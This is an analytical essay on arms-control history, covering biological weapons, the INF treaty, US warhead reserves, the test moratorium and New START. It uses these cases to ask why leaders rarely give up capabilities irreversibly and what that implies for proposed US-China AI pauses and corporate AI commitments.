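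Russia could have left the treaty lawfully with six months' notice. Coats thought it chose to cheat instead because the treaty would keep restraining the United States while Russia quietly built its force. A leader considering a permanent sacrifice faces the same risk, because a follower might stay in the agreement and cheat without giving the warning that an open withdrawal would.

### How soon the American missiles came back

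President Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. The United States gave formal notice on 2 February 2019, and the treaty ended on 2 August. On 18 August the Pentagon fired a version of the navy's Tomahawk cruise missile from a launcher on land, and it flew more than 500 kilometres. The launcher belonged to the same family as those in Romania. American officials had said that the launchers in Romania lacked the software and equipment to fire a Tomahawk, but the test did little to calm Russian suspicions.

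The 16 days between withdrawal and test understate the rebuild time. The Pentagon had been studying new missiles since December 2017, which the treaty allowed as long as it did not build or fly them. The army received its first battery of launchers for land-based Tomahawks in December 2022, five years after those studies began and a little over three years after the treaty ended. Even that was quick for a new weapon system, because the Tomahawk already existed. If the treaty had also banned the navy's Tomahawks, the army would have had to wait for a new missile, and rivals would have had more warning.

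### Slow detection, substitutes and China

| | Biological weapons | Intermediate-range missiles |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty takes effect | 1975 | 1988 |
| Cheating begins | 1975, under a programme expanded from 1971 | Probably by the mid-2000s |
| Strong evidence reaches Washington | 1989, from a defector | By late 2011, from flight tests |
| Main American substitutes | Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons at first, vaccines | Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and long-range missiles |
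| American response | Diplomatic pressure and aid for conversion | Withdrawal and a first test in 2019, first battery in 2022 |

The United States needed more than 14 years to get strong evidence that the biological weapons ban had been violated, and at least three years from the first suspicious test to identify the violation of the missile treaty. Neither delay led to disaster. In 2017 the defence secretary, James Mattis, said that the Russian missile would not give Moscow a significant military advantage, which helps explain why the United States stayed in the treaty for almost eight years after concluding that Russia was in breach. The United States had a long time to respond because its other weapons meant that a rival could gain little by cheating.

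China contributed to the failure of the missile treaty, which it had never joined. When Trump announced the American withdrawal, he cited China's missiles as well as Russia's violation. In 2017 the American commander in the Pacific, Harry Harris, had told Congress that the treaty would have banned about 95% of the missiles in China's land-based force if China had joined. Russia's defence minister had also told his American counterpart in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty so that it could counter China, Iran and Pakistan. The United States and Russia proposed that year to open the treaty to all countries, but no others joined.

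It is hard to say whether the United States would have left the treaty over China alone. Russia's violation gave it a good legal reason to leave, and officials had spent years trying to bring Russia back into compliance. But when the US Army first sent its new launchers abroad, in April 2024, they went to the Philippines, within missile range of southern China. American ships and aircraft could already threaten the same targets, so the treaty had denied the United States some cheap and convenient options but left it able to respond.

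China also gave Moscow a motive to keep biological weapons. The two countries had fought on their border in 1969, and many of the Soviet scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed expected the weapons to be used against China. Even if Soviet leaders had fully believed Nixon, his promise would not have made them safer from China. Similarly, if the United States gave up an AI capability, China might not follow if it also wanted that capability to use against someone else.

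### How far AI has substitutes

A country that leads in AI could give up some uses of it, much as Nixon gave up biological weapons. The United States would lose almost nothing by keeping its models from designing such weapons, since it does not want them and has other ways to retaliate against a country that uses them. It could probably also give up AI-controlled attacks on a rival's nuclear command systems. Like the Pershing II, that capability might frighten a rival far more than the rest of the arsenal does, and the United States could still deter an attack without it.

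General-purpose AI is different because people use it for many things. A country without its best models would be worse at finding flaws in its software, designing medicines and building better AI. Human experts could do some of this work, but far more slowly. The closest substitute for a deleted model is another model, but a leader that had destroyed the necessary chips could not run one at scale.

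Nuclear weapons are the most important substitute the United States has. If Fearon is right that AI will not let anyone safely disarm a nuclear power, nuclear weapons would still protect the country's survival after a rival had overtaken it in AI, but not its economy or influence, because few rivals would believe a threat of nuclear war over a better model. If Fearon is wrong, they might fail when the United States most needed them.

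There may also be much less time to detect cheating in AI. In Gan's illustrative model, a cheating follower catches up with a paused leader within 12 months. If intelligence agencies were as slow as they were with the Russian missile, they would need three years after noticing a suspicious project to establish what it was. The United States could tolerate that delay in 2008 because it had thousands of other missiles.

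## The US warhead reserve and readiness to test again

After the Cold War the United States took thousands of nuclear warheads off its missiles and stopped testing, but it stored many of the warheads and kept its Nevada test site ready so that it could reverse both decisions. Keeping these options made the limits acceptable to people in Washington who would otherwise have opposed them, but it also gave other countries a reason to doubt that the limits would last. The last treaty capping American and Russian strategic warheads expired in February 2026, so both countries are now free to deploy their reserve warheads.

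### The hedge of 1994

The START I treaty of 1991 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union 6,000 strategic warheads each under its counting rules. START II, signed in 1993, would have lowered the limit to 3,500 or less. Both treaties covered missiles, bombers and the number of warheads they carried, but neither required either country to destroy warheads. The United States could, for example, remove two of the three warheads from a Minuteman III missile and store them.

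The Clinton administration's 1994 Nuclear Posture Review set a policy of leading in reductions while keeping the ability to reverse them. The United States would store enough warheads, and leave enough room on its missiles and bombers, to return to START I levels within about three years. Ford recalls that William Perry, the defence secretary, spoke of balancing American leadership with "hedging against an uncertain future".

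The hedge was meant to guard against both a resurgent, hostile Russia and a fault in one type of warhead. Three years was soon enough to respond to Russia, because its economy had collapsed and a serious military recovery would have taken longer. The United States relied on a small number of warhead types, so a flaw in one could have disabled a large part of the force until stored warheads of another type replaced it. This risk mattered more once testing had stopped, because engineers could no longer explode a warhead to find out whether a repair had worked. The country had also stopped making plutonium cores in quantity in 1989, so it relied on stored warheads instead of new production.

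Ford argues that the United States would not have cut so far without this insurance. That can't be tested, but the reserve did not prevent deep cuts. The total stockpile, including the reserve, fell from about 11,000 warheads in 1994 to 3,748 in 2023.

Later administrations hoped to shrink the reserve further by relying on the ability to build new warheads. In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) traces this idea through the Bush administration's planning and into President Obama's. The approach has been slow to work. In November 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after American warheads, announced that the country could make a specialised weapons material for the first time in 20 years (*U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years*, 2026). Stored warheads are a far more dependable hedge than a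 closed production line.

### What the sceptics got for ending tests

The United States last exploded a nuclear device in September 1992. Congress then imposed a nine-month moratorium, after which the government could carry out up to 15 more tests. All testing had to end in 1996 unless another country tested after that date. President Clinton extended the moratorium instead of resuming tests, and in 1995 he backed a treaty banning every nuclear explosion, however small.

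Sceptics in Congress and the weapons laboratories worried that warheads would deteriorate undetected and that experienced designers would leave. The government offered them a programme to maintain warheads without testing, and promised to stay ready to test again.

The programme, known as stockpile stewardship, gave the laboratories supercomputers, powerful lasers and money for experiments that use plutonium but stop short of a nuclear chain reaction. The government also kept staff and equipment in Nevada so that it could resume testing, at first within two to three years. By the late 2010s it estimated that it would need six to ten months to prepare a simple test and two to three years to prepare a fully instrumented one. Clinton announced that if his officials could no longer vouch for a type of warhead that was critical to deterrence, he would be prepared to withdraw from the test ban,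 in consultation with Congress.

The arrangement was a kind of conditional reversibility, in which people who depend on a capability agree to give it up because they know they can get it back under certain conditions. Here, those people also helped judge whether the conditions had been met, since the laboratory directors report every year on whether the United States needs to test.

The laboratory directors have never said that the US needs to resume testing. They may be right, as the stewardship programme has taught them a great deal about how warheads age. But the programme also gave the laboratories large budgets for work other than testing, and so a reason to be content with the moratorium. Readiness to test reassured the sceptics at first, but the stewardship programme probably did more to make the moratorium last.

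The bargain did not win over the Senate, which rejected the test-ban treaty 51 to 48 in 1999. During the negotiations, India had complained that the treaty would let the nuclear powers go on improving their weapons in laboratories, and the American safeguards made that complaint much easier to defend. India refused to sign in 1996 and tested its own weapons two years later, though it had security reasons for wanting a bomb and might have tested anyway.

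### Deterring cheats with the power to rebuild

The reserve backs up an American force of well over a thousand deployed warheads. Some strategists have asked whether the ability to rebuild could keep the peace by itself if no country had warheads. In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell argued that it could. "Factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation," he wrote. In his view, a country would know that it had little to gain by breaking a disarmament agreement, because its rivals could soon build bombs too.

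Schell called this weaponless deterrence, and Ford calls the deliberate version countervailing reconstitution. The knowledge that makes disarmament reversible would also deter cheating, so a familiar objection to disarmament becomes an argument for it. Proposals for an AI pause in which either side could resume development use the same reasoning.

Strategists have proposed several ways to keep the ability to rebuild a nuclear arsenal, with very different rebuild times. In a collection published in 1997, Mazarr described an arrangement in which countries would dismantle their weapons and store the parts, so that they could reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. In a 1993 study, the RAND Corporation imagined the major powers keeping a small number of weapons and the capacity to build hundreds more, or even one or two thousand, within months.

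Schelling, one of the critics, expected that governments in a disarmed world would have plans to rearm at a moment's notice and to attack each other's nuclear plants. "Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis," he wrote. If war seemed likely, each government would have to assume that the others were about to start building bombs, and the first to finish might use its bombs before the others had any.

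Rebuilding faster does not shorten the lead of a country that rearms first. Suppose two disarmed countries can each make a bomb in six months, and one starts two months before the other notices and follows. The first country will have the world's only bombs for two months. If both could build in three months, its lead would still be two months, and both governments would have less time to negotiate.

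The strategist Herman Kahn saw a related danger in hidden weapons. A secret store of 50 warheads adds about 3% to the cheat's force if each side has 1,550, but gives the cheat a monopoly if nobody else has any. Kahn thought the ability to rearm could help deter cheating on arms control, but he preferred arsenals large enough to make small violations unimportant.

Mazarr replied that countries racing to rearm would be very unlikely to plan to fire each weapon as soon as it was ready. Ford is not convinced, because the winner of such a race would be tempted to strike unless the loser's facilities could survive an attack. Bruce Blair, a leading advocate of taking nuclear forces off alert, suggested that the first weapons to return to readiness would stabilize the rest of the rearmament. Ford points out that this comes close to admitting that armed and ready forces are more stable than dismantled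 ones.

Protecting the ability to rebuild would also be harder than protecting a missile submarine, because an attacker might stop the whole effort by destroying an assembly plant, a warhead store or the links between them. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz think governments could put such facilities deep underground. Ford answers that the entire system, including the means of delivering the finished weapons, would have to keep working after an attack.

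Other weaknesses would remain even if the factories were safe. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz described an aggressor seizing a city like Hamburg before its victim could rearm, and betting that nobody would start a nuclear war to get it back. A country that feared a neighbour's tanks might also want the bomb, and the prospect of others rearming would do little to stop it, since it might prefer a world with nuclear weapons to being at the neighbour's mercy. And as more countries prepared to rebuild their weapons, each would face more potential rivals, so a single breach could set off rearmament in many places at once.

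The former weapons inspector David Kay argued that officials would try very hard not to find a violation if finding one meant restarting a nuclear arms race. He gave the example of Allied inspectors who overlooked German violations of the Treaty of Versailles between the world wars.

Ford concludes that the ability to rebuild their arsenals can help countries reduce them, whether or not it could ever sustain complete disarmament. The American experience supports the claim about reductions but offers little evidence about complete disarmament, because the United States always kept a large force in service alongside its stored reserve.

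### How the reserve looks to others

A warhead reserve a country keeps as insurance looks the same as one it keeps for a sudden build-up, because the warheads sit in the same bunkers and fit the same missiles. Russian officials have complained about this since the 1990s. Under START II, Russia would have had to scrap most of its land-based missiles with multiple warheads, while the United States could have met much of its obligation by removing warheads from missiles it kept.

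In 1994, the year of the hedge, the United States and Russia were also setting up a joint working group on safeguards, transparency and irreversibility. The group dealt with nuclear material that neither military needed any more (Mayhew, Sokov and Bernstein, 2025, *The Balance of Confidence and Feasibility in Irreversible Nuclear Disarmament*). Three years later, Clinton and Russian president Boris Yeltsin agreed that the next treaty should include the destruction of warheads. They never negotiated that treaty, and START II never took effect. Before the Moscow Treaty of 2002, Russia's foreign ministry asked for reductions that were irreversible and not just on paper, but the treaty let both sides store the warheads they removed.

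New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and again set no limit on stored ones. The United States met its limit on launchers partly by disabling four of the 24 missile tubes on each of its 14 Ohio-class submarines. From 2018, Russia complained that it could not confirm that these 56 tubes were unusable. Congress has since funded the reopening of tubes on these submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Russia's complaint was justified, although Russia may have raised it partly to gain bargaining power and has a large warhead reserve of its own.

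Countries without nuclear weapons object for a different reason. They gave up the bomb under the Non-Proliferation Treaty in return for a promise of disarmament, and a permanent capacity to rebuild would leave the nuclear powers with a special status even after they had dismantled every weapon. The German scholar Harald Müller adds that a permanent virtual arsenal would create a class of "arsenal-keepers" with an interest in preventing its abolition. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which non-nuclear states negotiated without the nuclear powers, requires any nuclear power that joins to eliminate its weapons programme irreversibly, but none has joined.

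Non-nuclear states have had less success in defining what they want. Mayhew and colleagues report that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty broadly accept the principle of irreversibility but don't agree on what it means. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 all discussed it and ended without consensus documents. Mayhew and colleagues also point out that the measures that inspire the most confidence are the most expensive and intrusive. Non-nuclear states can reasonably ask for measures that would make rebuilding take longer, but no measure can guarantee that rebuilding won't happen.

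### After New START

Russia stopped taking part in New START in 2023 but said it would respect its limits. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to them for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. No formal agreement followed, and the treaty ended on 5 February 2026. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments talked.

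Six months later there were no talks. The United States wanted a "better" agreement that included China, according to *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, and a source told the paper that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen in November and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to Blinova (2026) in the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization*), but that statement of intent doesn't limit any country's warheads.

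By early December neither the United States nor Russia had announced that it was loading reserve warheads. Outsiders would struggle to tell if either was, because inspections stopped in 2020 and Russia stopped exchanging data in 2023. The United States appears not to have decided. Congress has ordered the Pentagon to plan for putting more warheads on Minuteman missiles, and Balzer (2026) argued in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* at the end of October that the administration "would be right" to load more. But the Arms Control Association reported that senior Pentagon officials, previewing a review of nuclear forces in August, emphasised shorter-range weapons and did not address whether the strategic force would grow.

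The reserve therefore allowed the United States to let the treaty lapse without deciding at once how many warheads it needed, because it could still deploy more later. The Federation of American Scientists estimated in 2025 that the country had about 1,930 warheads in reserve and 1,770 deployed.

The same freedom has made an agreement harder to reach. Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, blamed the end of New START on Washington's declared readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability", according to Sputnik's *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear* (2026). He presumably meant the reserve. His account is self-serving, since Russia had already suspended the treaty, but it shows that a rival can treat a hedge as a hostile act before anyone uses it.

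Loading the reserve onto missiles would also leave the United States with fewer spare warheads. Americans who favour a build-up say the country may have to deter Russia and China at the same time, whereas planners in 1994 had a resurgent Russia in mind. A warhead loaded for this purpose could no longer replace one of a faulty type, and the United States cannot quickly make more. Russia could respond by loading its own reserve. If each country added 1,000 warheads to a force of 1,550, they would still be equal, but both would have far fewer in storage for the next emergency.

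### Testing "on an equal basis"

The other hedge came into question on 30 October 2025, when Trump announced that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, point out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads, and routinely does so without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump meant nuclear explosions and others thought he meant missile tests, and statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the matter. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

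Within a week, before the confusion had cleared, Putin told officials to draw up proposals for possible preparations for a nuclear test. The United States had changed nothing at its test site, but a brief mention of using its hedge was enough to make Russia consider doing the same.

The United States would probably lose by resuming full tests. It has carried out more than 1,000 to China's 45, so China would learn far more from a general return to testing. Experts made this argument to Losey (2025), in *Experts*, predicting that other countries would follow an American test with their own and catch up. Readiness to test helped persuade sceptics to accept the moratorium, and it would still matter if an important warhead failed. But it is a poor way to punish a rival, because the rival would also test and improve its weapons.

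By early December 2026 the United States had announced no nuclear explosion. On 30 September it set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada, in an experiment that NNSA (2026) said would improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment with allegations that China is testing in secret. A country can muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which weakens the shock waves that reach foreign instruments. Better detection would help the United States find out whether the allegations are true without giving China a reason to test openly, as an American nuclear test would.

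## What the cases show about why leaders rarely make such offers

No leader in the six cases gave up a capability that it expected to need and could neither rebuild soon nor replace. The bans on biological weapons and on missiles have separate rows in the table because they ended differently.

| Case | What the leader would give up, or did | Rebuild time | Could rivals confirm it? | Remaining hedge | Outcome |
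|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American restraint, a 2026 proposal | The ability to destroy rival states with AI | Perhaps days, if the government can retrain its models | Hardly | Most American AI, and ordinary weapons | Washington has not adopted it |
| Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023–26 | Training stronger models before safeguards were ready | None, because the board could change the policy | Only in part | All its models, chips and staff | Anthropic withdrew the promise |
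| Plan A, a 2026 proposal | AI development beyond expert level, for five years | Days | Largely, with equipment that nobody has built yet | The ability to restart, and to destroy the other side's chips | Neither government has adopted it |
| Atomic bombs, 1946 | All American bombs, as one of the last steps | Unknown, but shorter than a newcomer's | Not fully, because nobody could rule out hidden bombs | The bombs themselves, until controls worked | The Soviet Union refused, and tested its own bomb in 1949 |
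| Biological weapons, 1969 | Weapons stocks and offensive research | Short for restarting work, longer for an arsenal | The destruction, but not the absence of secret work | Nuclear weapons, chemical weapons at first, vaccines | Moscow cheated, but the US never rebuilt |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1987 | 846 American missiles | Five years from first studies to first battery | Yes, while inspections lasted | Missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft, and long-range missiles | Russia cheated, and the US left in 2019 |
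| Warhead reserve and test moratorium, 1990s onwards | Thousands of deployed warheads, and nuclear tests | About three years to reload under the 1994 plan; six months to three years to test | Deployed warheads until 2020; stored warheads never | The stored warheads and the Nevada test site | The last treaty expired in 2026; the moratorium holds |

The 1946 offer came closest to a real sacrifice, because the United States had nothing to replace the bomb with. Five explanations might account for leaders' general caution, and they do not all lead to the same predictions.

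### The value of keeping a choice open

If leaders hold back because they fear losing a hedge, they should give up capabilities mainly when they have a substitute, can rebuild soon or see little use for the capability. Most of the cases in the table fit this pattern. The United States gave up biological weapons and kept nuclear ones, gave up one class of missile and kept the others, and stored many of the warheads it took off its missiles. Anthropic's stated reason for withdrawing its promise also amounts to lost option value, because a company that had paused alone could no longer have influenced its competitors.

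An example outside the six cases supports the same conclusion. Four nuclear powers have voluntarily stopped making plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons, without a treaty. Pavel Podvig, a nuclear analyst quoted in *The Irreversibility Paradox*, thinks this has lasted because none of them needs more of either, and that this matters more than any agreement or inspection would.

The trouble with this explanation is that almost any reluctance can look like prudent hedging afterwards. It also covers only what the leader would lose by making an offer, not what it would gain. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, points out that a state has reason to reassure another only if the other would otherwise harm it. In 1946 the Soviet Union had no way to strike American cities, and Anthropic's competitors can outsell it but not attack it. If Burdette and Demelash are right that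 preventive war over AI is unlikely, an AI leader may see little to gain from an irreversible offer, even if it would lose little by making one.

### Concessions that endanger whoever makes them

Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that a state that only wants to be safe often has to make itself more vulnerable to prove it. When defence is easier than attack, even aggressive states buy mostly defensive weapons, so buying them reveals nothing about a state's motives, and a peaceful state has to make a much larger concession to stand out. Montgomery finds that a state can reveal its motives without risk only when offensive and defensive forces are easy to tell apart and neither attack nor defence has the advantage.

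On this account, gestures that sacrifice little should fail to persuade, and leaders should seldom make ones that sacrifice a lot. Soviet officials did dismiss Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons, which sacrificed little, and others could infer little about OpenAI's long-term intentions from its 11-day pause. Montgomery's examples include two Soviet leaders. Nikita Khrushchev cut the Soviet army heavily in the 1950s but relied more on nuclear missiles, and the Cold War went on. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw tank divisions from Eastern Europe. This was far more convincing but dangerous for him, since communist governments across the region fell the following year.

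Yoder adds that a country that cuts its forces to reassure one state also becomes weaker against all the others, so even honest governments hesitate. Dishonest governments can then pass as peaceful by doing equally little. In two of the cases, China was one of those other states, and it gave Moscow a reason to keep biological weapons and later to want to leave the missile treaty.

The missile treaty fits Montgomery's argument less well. It calmed Soviet leaders by removing a missile that could arrive in ten minutes, while the United States kept enough other weapons to stay safe. Soviet leaders did not have to learn anything about American motives, which is the advantage of foreclosure over other gestures. Montgomery's argument therefore explains why leaders fail to prove good intentions better than it explains why they keep particular weapons.

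General-purpose AI looks like an especially hard case because the same model can find a software flaw for its owner to fix or for an attacker to exploit, so a leader cannot show that it is peaceful by building only defensive models.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom make arms control deals because inspectors who check compliance also learn things that would be useful in a war. Like Powell on war, they ask why two sides don't make a deal that would save them both money, in this case the money spent on an arms race. Fear of cheating alone doesn't explain it, because a state could prove its compliance by letting in enough inspectors.

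In their model, one state may secretly arm while another watches it. Let τ be the chance that the watching state detects an attempt to arm in any one period. A deal is possible only if

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

A state gains by cheating if the level of inspection is below τ_min, but if it is above τ_max, the watching state learns so much about its rival's weaknesses that it would rather attack or build up its own forces than keep the deal. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no level of inspection will satisfy both sides.

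If inspectors learned only whether the other side was arming, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With perfect inspection, the watching state would discover any cheating at once and could respond just as well as it could have without a deal.

This result depends on the watching state keeping its ability to respond. A leader that has destroyed its capability would see the follower cheating but could not respond in kind. Solving the inspection problem would therefore make many more agreements possible, but it would not by itself make irreversible ones safe.

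Coe and Vaynman's historical cases support their argument well. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, so the limits could be checked without inspectors. They never agreed to limit armies or aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain objected to inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had, and France would then have doubted Britain's promise to help against Germany. In the 1990s Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors even after suspending his weapons programmes. The inspectors wanted to search his palaces and the office responsible for his personal security while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

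Among the six cases, the 1946 talks fit most clearly, because the Soviet Union would have had to reveal its mines and laboratories to a country with atomic bombs. The missile treaty also fits. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them itself. The two sides agreed after American officials devised a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a Soviet factory was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

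The Biological Weapons Convention is harder to explain because both superpowers signed it even though nobody could verify compliance from outside. The United States could accept this because it thought the weapons were of little use, so the explanation again depends on option value. The theory doesn't explain Anthropic's case either, since the company could have let auditors in and would still have feared its competitors.

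The theory also suggests that a US-China pause would be harder than it looks in Gan's example, where monitoring uses resources but does not expose either country to attack. If each government also feared what inspectors might learn, it would fund less monitoring and the pause would fail sooner.

### Opponents at home

If domestic politics explains why leaders rarely make such offers, they should give up more when nobody else has to approve, and agreements that need approval should include ways out. There is good evidence for both. Nixon renounced biological weapons on his own authority. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev withdrew many of their short-range nuclear weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty, inspections or much debate in Washington. By contrast, President Clinton attached safeguards to the test ban, and the Senate still rejected it. Before the missile treaty,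 Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, urged Reagan to insist on a right to withdraw. Nunn feared that the Soviet advantage in tanks might one day make the missiles necessary again.

Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are powerful only because inspections are usually too weak to reassure them. That may be true of opponents who fear cheating, but sceptics of the test ban also worried that warheads would deteriorate, which no inspection of Russia could have prevented.

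Some opponents also doubt that their own government would act on what inspectors found. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group, complains that Washington is reluctant to confront cheats and often keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. The missile treaty gives this complaint some support, since the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. A critic who expects such inaction will want to keep weapons in storage however good the inspections are.

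Voters at home also make it harder for a leader to offer something short of foreclosure. Yoder reviews experiments in which voters punish leaders less for breaking a reassuring promise than for backing down from a threat, or don't punish the broken promise at all. Leaders therefore cannot count on voters to hold them to a promise of restraint.

Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that when a rival's politics become unsettled, a government that had been sure the rival would cheat may decide an agreement is worth the risk, provided the monitoring is strict. In late 1986 Gorbachev's advisers were studying how the Iran-Contra scandal had affected Reagan, and in September 1987 American officials were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate. Vaynman thinks these doubts probably made the missile treaty possible.

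This explanation does not fit Anthropic, which needed no legislature's consent to make or keep its promise. But domestic opposition would matter a good deal for an American government offer on AI. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, for example, McGuire expects no good faith from Beijing and recommends only a narrow dialogue, combined with maximum pressure through export controls.

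### Leaders who want to use their lead

Some leaders may simply want to exploit their advantage. Such leaders would likely refuse even safe and verifiable limits, or offer only those that would keep their rivals in second place. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (Maurer, 2018) identifies advantage as one of three purposes of arms control, alongside disarmament and stability, and finds that governments usually pursue several at once. The testing moratorium, for example, preserved the large American lead in test experience. The 1946 plan would also have left Americans as the only people with experience of making a bomb.

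Coe and Vaynman object that a government that values superiority should still prefer to get it as cheaply as possible, through a deal that preserves its lead. This is fair when such a deal is available, but it doesn't apply when the rival wants the leader to destroy the source of its superiority.

A leader that wants to use its lead is hard to distinguish from one that wants to keep a hedge, since neither gives up anything important. In September 2026 the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, ruled out an AI pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress. Both an official who feared being overtaken and one who hoped to dominate would say this. CSIS cites the American claim that AI will decide military power alongside Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, but neither statement shows what its author would do with the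 lead.

Past conduct gives some guidance on whether a leader wants insurance or domination. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union while it had no bomb, but the government did not, so a leader can insist on keeping an advantage without using it to destroy a rival. A better test would be to offer the leader shared control, through chips that either side could lock. A leader that wanted to dominate would refuse, but one that only wanted insurance should be interested if it trusted the lock, because it could still use the chips when both sides agreed there was an emergency.

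### Do flexible agreements last longer?

*The Irreversibility Paradox* compares six agreements and concludes that lost option value explains more of the cases than the other four explanations do. It reasons that if lost option value is the main obstacle, agreements that preserve options should be easier to make and perhaps more durable.

| Agreement | What it did | Ways out or room for manoeuvre | What became of it |
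|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1975 | Banned biological weapons | Right to withdraw; no inspections | Still in force, despite Soviet cheating |
| INF Treaty, 1988 | Abolished a class of missile | Right to withdraw; no end date | Ended in 2019, after 31 years |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991 | Withdrew many short-range nuclear weapons | Not legally binding | By 2023 the US judged Russia's forces inconsistent with its pledges |
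| Plutonium Management and Disposition Agreement, 2000 | Was to dispose of 34 tons of Russian and 34 tons of American plutonium | Few, once the plutonium was gone | Russia suspended it in 2016 |
| New START, 2011 | Limited deployed strategic warheads | Right to withdraw; fixed end date; each side chose its own mix of forces | Expired in 2026, after 15 years |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Restricted Iran's nuclear programme | Iran kept some centrifuges | The US left in 2018 |

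The study found that the agreements that lasted longest had flexible terms, typically a right to withdraw or an end date. It suggests this is because flexible agreements are easier to get through a divided legislature, and because governments can revise them, or adjust their own policies within them, when circumstances change.

Both reasons are plausible, but six very different agreements cannot establish the finding. The missile treaty required the weapons it covered to be destroyed and had no end date, yet it lasted twice as long as the more flexible New START. It had the same withdrawal clause as New START and the Biological Weapons Convention, so the clause cannot explain why the three lasted different lengths of time. The convention has done best of the six, but the Soviet Union violated it for 17 years, so an agreement can endure without restraining everyone who signed it.

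States also choose how flexible to be, which makes comparison difficult. They may insist on flexible terms when relations are already poor. Those agreements would tend to fail early because of the poor relations, making flexibility look worse than it is. States may also accept loose terms for weapons they hardly want, as the United States did with biological weapons, and those agreements might last whatever their terms. Stigma may also help agreements last. Wilton Park's *Moving forward on Irreversibility in Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) suggests changing how societies value nuclear weapons as one way to keep countries disarmed, and few countries today would admit to wanting biological weapons.

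New START was still in force when the study appeared. Its expiry since then counts against the finding, because the end date was one of the features that made the treaty flexible. After the one extension the treaty allowed, its limits lapsed without either government having to withdraw. The flexible terms helped Obama win 71 votes in the Senate, so they may have both made the treaty possible and limited how long it could last.

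### Offers that leave no record

Nobody knows how rare irreversible offers are. Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them only somewhat more frequent than wars between states. But that figure also includes reversible agreements, and it leaves out offers that never led to an agreement.

We do not know how often leaders seriously considered an irreversible offer, so we cannot rank the five explanations with much confidence. Suppose a historian finds five such offers over 50 years. If governments considered ten, they went ahead half the time, and we need to explain why they dropped the other five. If they considered 100, something stopped them in 95% of cases. If they considered only five, we need to explain why the idea so seldom occurred to anyone.

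When leaders drop an offer in private, the only record may be a memo that stays secret for decades. Opening the archives can change what historians know. In the public record of the early missile talks, the United States demanded inspections and the Soviet Union refused them. Only later evidence revealed that American officials had come to share some of the Soviet objections. AI companies have no general duty to publish their old board papers, so historians may never learn what their directors considered.

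The six cases are also biased because the leader in each is the United States or an American company. American governments face a powerful Senate and a free press, which probably makes domestic opposition look more important and easier to document than it would in a study of Chinese or Soviet decisions.

### How AI changes the balance

AI leads are short. China Books Review's *Before parity* reports that Anthropic's founder expects Chinese and open-source developers to match the company's Mythos model within six to twelve months, whereas the American atomic monopoly lasted four years. A leader that expects to be matched soon loses less by giving up its lead, but it also has less time to recover if the follower cheats. In Gan's example, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much computing power as the leader. Deterring it would take about 2.7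 times as much monitoring, more than either side would pay for at Gan's baseline cost.

Short times therefore favour stopping early over destroying hardware. *AI breakout time* proposes borrowing the approach of the Iran deal, which aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb. For AI, this would mean stopping about a year's work short of the dangerous threshold. Each side would keep its data centres and have time to respond if the other continued.

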